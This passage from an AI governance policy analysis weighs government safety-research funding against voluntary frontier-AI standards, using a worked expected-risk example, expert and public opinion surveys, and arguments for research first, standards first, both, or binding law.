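Government researchers can also use classified information that companies don't have. CSET wants the US institute and the national laboratories to continue using this information to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Without this help, a company could easily set its own danger threshold too high or too low.

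Voluntary standards also give safety researchers access to models. Government institutes test unreleased models mostly because companies have agreed to let them. Independent researchers are in a weaker position, and CSET notes that they would need legal protection against losing their accounts or being sued for studying a model's dangers. Companies could promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. This would cost companies little and could begin immediately.

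However, both measures need the same few people. The six Accord signatories must find auditors who understand frontier models, and governments want people with similar skills to run tests. If each audit took ten specialists, the six audits would need 60, about half the number of technical staff AISI has recruited. An audit firm that hired them from AISI would strengthen the standard but weaken AISI's research. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would give the government more freedom to hire technical experts, but it would not quickly increase the number of experts available. Grants to train new researchers would increase that number, but only after a few years.

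The interaction also changes the worked example. With a 40% chance of a law and no other measures, the average reduction in risk is 0.08 points. The table adds research, standards or both, with everything in place before the danger arrives:

| Measures | Chance of law | Effect of law, in points | Direct effect, in points | Gain over no measures, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 40% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 |
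| Both, and standards help the law | 50% | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Both, and standards hinder the law | 30% | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.01 |

If the standards make a law less likely, using both measures still does some good, but research alone would do twice as much. Research also improves the law, so more benefit is lost if the standards prevent it. Standards are therefore worth adding to research only if they lower the chance of a law by less than 6 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points without the research.

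### What experts rank highest

No published survey seems to ask experts to choose between research funding and voluntary standards. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* covers the broader question of what the field should aim for, but the think tank shares the results only on request. Other surveys ask about particular safety practices, which a government could fund, a company could adopt or a law could require.

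*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey in which more than 100 US national security practitioners rated ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk from one to five. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey and began collecting responses on 30 April 2026. Testing and evaluation came first, with 74% giving it a four or five, followed by technical safeguards at 69%. International coordination came last. The survey's summary gives higher figures, 79% for testing and evaluation and 74% for technical safeguards, perhaps because it leaves out people who were unsure.

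The practitioners' first choice supports both measures, since public money pays for better tests, and standards get companies to run them. It is weaker evidence on whether the tests should be compulsory. Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard, but they disagreed on its form. The most popular option, a combination of federal and industry-specific rules, got 36%.

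Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. The experts judged each measure against four kinds of risk, including attacks on critical services and weapons of mass destruction, so agreement varied with the risk:

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk, % |
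|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91 |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86 |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87 |
| Thresholds, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78 |

These results are encouraging for the content of voluntary standards, because outside audits are central to the White House Accord. But Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised the companies. A voluntary audit guarantees none of these conditions. People from industry might have known more about the practical difficulties, but they made up only 7.9% of the sample.

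*New Survey*, an earlier study by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found similarly strong support for audits, risk assessments and tests of dangerous capabilities among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Their agreement in 2023 makes it harder to argue that companies and governments still need years of discussion before choosing where to start.

Specialists in technical safety are optimistic about research. *Expert Survey* (2025), from the think tank IAPS, asked 53 of them to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas for importance and for how much progress seemed possible. All but one of the specialists gave at least one area a score of four or more on both. This is to be expected, because a specialist who thought nothing in the field was worth doing would probably have left it. The ranking of areas would be more useful to a funder than the general optimism.

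A European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), surveyed experts over several rounds about priorities for AI governance. The experts ranked evaluating the safety of advanced models and regulating computing power among the highest priorities. They ranked citizen participation last, although several stressed its importance in written answers.

### What the public prefers

Americans prefer compulsory standards to voluntary ones when asked to choose. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Most of the questions presented each option with the strongest objection to it, which gave respondents some reason to hesitate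 before choosing regulation.

Americans also have very little trust in companies to write the rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults published in July, 43% said that industry-drafted regulations mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% said they mainly protect the public. Voters may therefore be less reassured by a standard like the Accord, which would reduce the risk that it forestalls a law.

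The preference for government looks weaker in an experiment that made people weigh several things at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied randomly and independently. For example, one policy might put safety first and leave enforcement to technology companies, while the other put innovation first under government control. This design let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

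People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety ahead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it relied on government control rather than self-regulation. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. The policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people might answer differently about a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe. But the result suggests many people care more about the aim of a policy than about who enforces it.

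People may not see the two approaches as alternatives. Gallup found that majorities of Americans favour government regulation, independent testing and cooperation between companies on shared rules.

There is much less evidence on research funding. The AI Policy Institute found that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans would authorise the federal testing office, which is fairly close to funding research. In a 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 46.5% supported federal funding for AI research. The question was about AI research in general, so some opponents may have wanted less AI rather than less safety research.

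### Research first

The case for putting research first is that governments don't yet know which rules they will need, but will need people and information in any case. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate without regulating heavily now. Building a competent institution takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Taxpayers bear the cost, and AI companies face hardly any extra burden. People who expect AI to go well and people who expect it to go badly could both support this funding, since they disagree mainly about how governments should later use the capacity it builds.

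Research also stays useful if predictions about law are wrong, because it can improve a federal statute, a state law or a company's own framework. Obernolte says CAISI's evaluations help create a "regulatory toolbox" for regulators of particular industries.

Besides research, Winter and Bullock's programme includes reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers, which would normally need legislation. A government that funded only the research would know a great deal about the models that companies chose to share, but might still be unable to stop one. The case for research first is therefore weakest for someone who thinks governments already know enough and lack only the will to act.

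### Standards first

Someone who expects dangerous models within a year or two has a good reason to start with standards, because only developers can change how they train and release models in that time. A company can tighten its security next week, and it can also apply a standard to models it uses only internally. Starting with standards leaves legislators free to act later.

Supporters can also argue that voluntary action may alert governments to a danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, respondents who expected an early government restriction on a release took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' restraint would replace government action. The decision could therefore hasten regulation if officials treat it as a warning, or delay it if they think it solves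 the problem.

This case depends heavily on compliance. At half compliance, the assumed standards remove only 1.5% of the risk, which is little protection if the danger is two years away. A government that puts standards first should therefore care more about getting companies to adopt a few demanding precautions quickly than about how many topics the standards cover.

### Both together

CSET favours building on what companies already do. The US institute would work out good practice with them, while other government agencies would fund the science and share intelligence. Companies would then get guidance without each paying for all the research. The Future of AI Innovation Act takes a similar approach, combining voluntary standards, testing and new assessment tools in one bill.

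This could also be done before Congress acts. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is reviewing standards and how companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The Force could, for example, recommend that CAISSI write the tests that the Accord's auditors use.

A strong measure in a package can make a weak one harder to notice. If ministers announce a research programme and a company pledge on the same day, both look like progress, but the pledge may still do more harm than good by making a law less likely. The Senate bill would also order a review of federal regulations that may be holding back AI innovation, so a package could come with pressure for less regulation. Judging each measure separately would help, even if a government adopts them together.

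### Neither without binding law

On the assumptions used here, a law that is certain to pass would reduce risk by 0.2 points, compared with 0.015 for standards and at most 0.05 for research that improves the law. If officials and campaigners could raise the chance of a law by 8 points with the effort they now spend on a voluntary accord, the expected reduction would be 0.016 points, slightly more than the accord's direct effect. People who accept this argument would rather devote scarce political attention to the law. Some business leaders, as well as campaigners, want binding rules. Lau and colleagues report that one group of business leaders, Leadership Now Project, has called for compulsory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

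The argument is much stronger against voluntary standards than against research funding. A company pledge does some of what a law would do, so it can plausibly replace one. A test for dangerous capabilities can't stop a company from doing anything, and a regulator would need it from the first day. Refusing to fund research would help bring about a law only if legislators would otherwise treat the research as a substitute, and they could refuse both.

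Refusing standards also gives up whatever protection they would provide in the years before a law. To justify turning down an accord worth 0.015 points, a campaigner needs to believe that refusing it raises the chance of a law by at least 7.5 percentage points. That is easier to believe when a bill is close to a vote than when Congress has barely started to draft one.
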